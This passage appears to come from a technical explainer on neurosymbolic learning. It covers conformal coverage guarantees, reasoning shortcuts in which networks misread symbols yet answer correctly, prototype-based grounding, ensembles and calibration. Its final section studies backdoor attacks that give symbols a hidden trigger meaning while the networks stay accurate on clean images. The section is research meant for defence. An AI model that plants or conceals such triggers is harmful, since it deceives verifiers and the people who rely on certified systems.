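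In the photograph task, the rules don't distinguish dogs from horses or cars from trucks, because each pair has the same attributes. This lowers the guarantee for the label to 62%, although measured coverage was 89%. A variant of COCOCO lets users limit the size of the sets. With limits of two labels and five symbol combinations for chest X-rays, it covered 91% of the labels and 89% of the combinations, compared with guarantees of 82% and 77%.

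The digit result shows that calibration data can reveal errors that a robustness bound cannot, because the bound uses only the network's outputs. The network had learned without digit labels, and its most likely pair of digits was right only 13% of the time, although its sum was right 72% of the time. The calibration images were labeled with the correct digits, so the misreadings led to prediction sets containing all 100 possible pairs. However, COCOCO's guarantee doesn't cover perturbed images.

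### Two different claims of 90%

Coverage of 90% is easy to confuse with a query probability of at least 0.9 throughout a perturbation set. Suppose we test two detectors on photographs of traffic lights, half red and half green.

One detector outputs 0.95 for "red" for every photograph. A verifier can prove that this probability stays above 0.9 for every image in every perturbation set, but "red" is correct only half the time. Conformal prediction with a 90% coverage target would return both colours for every photograph.

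The other detector assigns a probability of 0.6 to the right colour for 92% of the photographs and to the wrong colour for the rest. Changing a photograph by one brightness level swaps its two outputs. About 920 of 1,000 calibration photographs have a score of 0.4, so the threshold, which is the 901st smallest score, is also 0.4. Each prediction set then contains only the more likely colour, and coverage is about 92%. But the probability of the right colour is never above 0.6, and it drops to 0.4 within the perturbation set of most photographs.

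If an attacker changed every photograph by one level, the second detector's coverage would fall to about 8%. Prediction sets that allow for the worst perturbation, as in *COLEP*, would keep their coverage, but only by including both colours every time, so they would be useless to a driver.

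## Do the certified symbols mean what their names say?

`red_light` is a label that a programmer gave to one of the network's outputs, and every robustness bound described so far would be just as valid if the label were `x17`. The bound is informative about red lights only if the output is high for images with a red light and low for images without one.

Whether a certified symbol means what its name says depends mostly on how engineers trained the network. Manginas and colleagues could measure the accuracy of their object detector because their videos had labels for the objects themselves. Such labels are expensive, so many teams train only on final answers, such as the sum of two digits or whether the car should stop. The symbols can then take on any meaning that produces the right answers.

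### Exchanging the pedestrian and the red light

Take the driving system of Marconato and colleagues, in which the car must stop exactly when there is a red light or a pedestrian. The training images have only the labels "stop" and "go". A network that confuses the two symbols fits these labels perfectly:

| In the image | Intended reading | Exchanged reading | Answer from either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
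| neither | neither | neither | go |
| red light | red light | pedestrian | stop |
| pedestrian | pedestrian | red light | stop |
| both | both | both | stop |

More training images would not help, since the table already covers every combination.

The robustness bound doesn't change either. Suppose an image shows a red light and no pedestrian, and a correctly trained network's outputs stay between 0.8 and 0.95 for "red light" and between 0.05 and 0.15 for "pedestrian" over the perturbation set. If the symbols are independent, the probability of "stop" is at least 1 − 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.81. Exchanging the names of the two outputs leaves this lower bound at 0.81, because the rule treats both symbols alike. The driving polynomial $b + a(1-r)(1-c)$ also stays the same if $r$ (red light) and $c$ (car in front) are exchanged.

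The error shows up when the rules change. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. In an emergency, the probability of "stop" is therefore the "pedestrian" output. Suppose there is a pedestrian on the road but no red light, and the exchanged network's outputs have the same ranges as before, high for "red light" and low for "pedestrian". The probability of "go" stays between 0.85 and 0.95, so a verifier would certify that the ambulance robustly drives on towards the pedestrian.

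### Counting the wrong readings

Marconato and colleagues call such a misreading a *reasoning shortcut*. Let *g* be the true combination of symbols in an image, $\alpha(g)$ the combination that the network reports, and $\beta(g)$ the answer that the rules derive from *g*. The map $\alpha$ is a reasoning shortcut if it changes at least one combination and

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ that occurs in the training data.}$$

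This is the deterministic version of the shortcut, in which the network assigns probability 1 to its reading. Every system that applies the rules correctly when the symbols are certain has the same deterministic shortcuts, so replacing DeepProbLog with a fuzzy logic doesn't remove them.

A rule can allow many shortcuts. Under the stopping rule, three of the four combinations lead to "stop", and the network can output any of these three for each one. This gives $3^3 = 27$ maps that fit the labels, of which 26 are shortcuts. With a third reason to stop, such as a stop sign, seven combinations lead to "stop" and the number of shortcuts is $7^7 - 1 = 823{,}542$.

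These counts assume that the network can learn any map. Deciding whether two binary digits differ has 15 shortcuts under this assumption, but only one if the same network reads each digit separately. That shortcut swaps 0 and 1, as happened in 11 of the 20 training runs by van Krieken and colleagues. In those 11 runs, the network got nearly every answer right while misreading nearly every digit. The network in the COCOCO digit experiment also got far more sums right than pairs of digits.

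Ordinary training cannot close this gap. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026) explain that the training objective adds up the probabilities of all combinations that fit the label, so how the total is divided among them doesn't matter. For example, nine pairs of digits add up to 10. A network that processes both images together could output "8 and 2" for all nine pairs and still achieve the lowest possible loss.

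A shortcut does no harm if people need only the final answers, and only for images like those in the training data. It matters when a certificate covers a symbol, when an explanation relies on one ("I stopped because of a red light"), or when engineers reuse one under new rules.

### When the labels leave only one reading

A network trained on digit addition can be much less likely to misread digits than one trained on digit comparison. Suppose the same network reads each image separately, and the training data include pairs in which both images show the same digit. Two 4s add up to 8, and no other digit gives 8 when doubled, so the network has to read a 4 as a 4 to get the sum right. In the comparison task, two 0s and two 1s both get the label "same", so the network can still swap 0 and 1. For addition, Marconato and colleagues report a theorem based on this condition, which limits the share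 of misread digits when the sums are nearly always right. For two images, the limit grows with the square root of the error rate in the sums, so 1% wrong sums could still go with about 10% wrong digits.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the question as a constraint problem. Each class of images needs a symbol, and the training labels restrict which symbols fit together. Suppose we know only that a 0 and a 3 add up to 3, and that a 1 and a 2 do as well. If each class must get a different digit from 0 to 3, eight assignments fit both sums, and seven of them are shortcuts, such as the one that swaps 1 and 2.

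They define a *discrimination property*, which holds when swapping two symbols in a valid assignment never gives another valid assignment. This property is necessary for excluding shortcuts, because a successful swap would produce a second valid assignment, but it is not sufficient. Their counterexample has three classes that follow one another in a cycle, like a simple traffic light that goes from red to green to amber and back to red. Swapping any two phases reverses the order and breaks the rules. But if a network shifts every phase by one, reading red as green, green as amber and amber as red, the order is still correct.

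Deciding whether the intended assignment is the only possible one is coNP-complete. A single alternative assignment proves that a shortcut exists and is quick to check, but no known method gives a short proof for every program that has no shortcuts. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete.

Despite these worst cases, the search was fast in practice. Takemura and colleagues use an answer set solver to look for alternatives to the intended assignment, stopping at 10,000. This took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks. If the solver finds a shortcut, a repair procedure picks a class to which the shortcut assigns the wrong symbol and adds a constraint that fixes that class to its correct symbol. In the four-digit example, fixing the 1 also fixes the 2 and leaves two assignments. (The paper's introduction gives four, but its appendix and a direct count give two.) Fixing the 0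 then leaves only the intended assignment.

The table shows six of the benchmarks. The repair column counts the constraints added when several classes may share a symbol.

| Task | Network outputs | Shortcuts | Shortcuts with a different symbol for each output | Constraints added in repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do two binary digits differ? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a few sums of digits from 0 to 4 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
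| sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| patterns of geometric shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 | 8 |
| dashcam images (BDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | 21 |
| traffic scenes (SDD-OIA) | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 | failed |

The dashcam repair had to fix all 21 outputs, which amounts to specifying what every symbol means. The failure in the last row is puzzling because each step fixes an output that was still free, so 21 steps should be enough, and the procedure was allowed 100. The implementation may differ from the published description. The large counts for shapes and driving are upper limits in one respect, because they come from a handful of synthetic examples and a full training set would rule out more assignments.

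A zero in the table does not rule out every shortcut. An ordinary classifier need not use every symbol. In the task with digits from 0 to 4, the training sums are 0+0, 0+1, 2+3 and 2+4. A network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets all four right, since 3+2 is 5 and 3+3 is 6. But it reads 3+4 as 2+3 and outputs 5 instead of 7. The analysis also considers only changes to individual symbols, so it misses shortcuts in which a network reads several objects together.

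Marconato and colleagues cite a theorem about probabilistic systems such as DeepProbLog. It implies that if a search covers every map the network could learn and finds no deterministic shortcut, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have the intended symbols. This also rules out mixtures of several wrong readings. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it is better support for a training plan than for a particular trained network.

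### One labelled image for each symbol

The most reliable remedy is to label the symbols directly, and even a few labels can help a lot. Galván-López and colleagues use a single labelled image per symbol. Their network maps each image to a point and is meant to place similar images close together. The *prototype* of a symbol is the average of the points for its labelled image and some altered copies of that image. A softmax over the negative squared distances from a new image's point to the prototypes gives the symbol probabilities, so the symbol with the nearest prototype is the most probable.

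During training, the program collects the symbol combinations that fit the label and gives the most weight to those that match the prototypes. For two images whose digits add up to 10, nine pairs fit the label, but only one matches what the labelled digits look like.

The models were trained on pairs of even or pairs of odd digits and tested on mixed pairs, a change that tends to expose shortcuts. The new method, which uses prototypes, read 96% of the digits correctly, compared with 27% for a similar method without them. On small Sudoku boards made of handwritten digits, the figures were 99% and 32%. An older method with prototypes did about as well as the new one, so the improvement seems to come from the labelled images used as prototypes and much less from the new training procedure. Handwritten 4s look fairly similar, though, so one example is a better guide to them than one photograph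 of a pedestrian is to what pedestrians look like at night or behind a parked van.

### Averaging over several readings

If the symbols remain ambiguous, the system's predictions can at least reflect that uncertainty. BEARS (Marconato et al., 2024) trains several networks to interpret the symbols differently while still fitting the labels, then averages their predictions.

Suppose the group consists of one network with the intended symbols and one with the pedestrian and the red light exchanged. For an image with only a pedestrian, they give these probabilities:

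| Quantity | Intended | Exchanged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| red light | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| stop, ordinary rule | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| stop, ambulance in an emergency | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The average is uncertain only about the question that the training labels left open. With the ranges from the earlier example, the average probability that the ambulance stops lies between 0.425 and 0.55 over the perturbation set, so a verifier could no longer certify "go".

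The system has to apply the rules to each network's symbols before averaging. If it averaged the symbols first and treated them as independent, the ordinary rule would give 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 instead of 0.91. This limitation is behind the independence dispute.

Averaging the networks' outputs makes the stated uncertainty more accurate because the average reflects how often such a network is wrong. In the digit comparison task, a single network is almost certain of every digit, but only 9 of 20 training runs learned the right reading. An average over all 20 would give the right reading a weight of about 0.45. The method fails if all the networks learn the same shortcut, since their average is then as confident as any one of them. Averaging also doesn't show which reading is right.

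### A stable 0.95 that is right 70% of the time

Shortcuts are one reason why a confident output can be wrong, but a network trained on correct symbol labels can be overconfident too. Its output for a symbol is *calibrated* if, for every value *p*,

$$P(\text{symbol is true} \mid \text{output} = p) = p$$

Suppose a detector outputs 0.95 for "red light" on 1,000 photographs, and 700 of them show a red light. Even if a verifier proves that the output stays between 0.94 and 0.96 over the perturbation set of every photograph, the detector is overconfident by 25 percentage points. The proof doesn't measure this error, because the verifier never uses the labels.

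Rules can magnify the error. If a conclusion needs two such symbols and they are independent, the circuit gives it a probability of 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.90. If each symbol is true 70% of the time, also independently, the conclusion holds only 49% of the time.

A hundred labelled photographs rated at 0.95 are enough to reveal the gap, because the measured share of red lights would typically be within about five points of 70%. A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled data. Dividing by about 3.5 turns an output of 0.95 into 0.70, and the certified range of 0.94 to 0.96 into one of about 0.69 to 0.71. The output is as stable as before, but a claim that it stays above 0.9 now correctly fails.

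The labels have to be for the symbols themselves. The exchanged network from the driving example could be perfectly calibrated for "stop" and still be badly wrong about pedestrians. For the same reason, a coverage guarantee for the final answer is little evidence that the symbols behind it are correct.

### Symbols with a hidden second meaning

In a backdoor attack, an attacker deliberately gives a symbol an extra meaning, so that "this is a 0" means "this is a 0, or the hidden trigger is present". *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, from September 2026, examined when logical rules limit the damage.

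How well the rules protect against an attack depends on whether they can produce the output the attacker wants. In one task, DeepProbLog multiplies a handwritten digit by a known digit. The product can't be 13, whatever the network outputs, and attacks aimed at 13 never succeeded, although most of them often worked on an ordinary network without rules. The rules gave practically no protection against attacks aimed at 0, which is always a possible product because the network only has to classify the image as a 0.

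Many outputs lie between these extremes. When the task is addition, a trigger that always causes the same misreading produces a given sum for only one value of the known digit, so such attacks succeeded at most about one time in ten. The rules gave only limited protection against an attacker who accepts any wrong answer.

Checking the symbols against labels may not reveal a backdoor, because the tampered networks in the arithmetic tasks were still about 98% accurate on ordinary images. A robustness bound for an ordinary image doesn't cover a trigger that changes even one pixel by more than the bound's radius.
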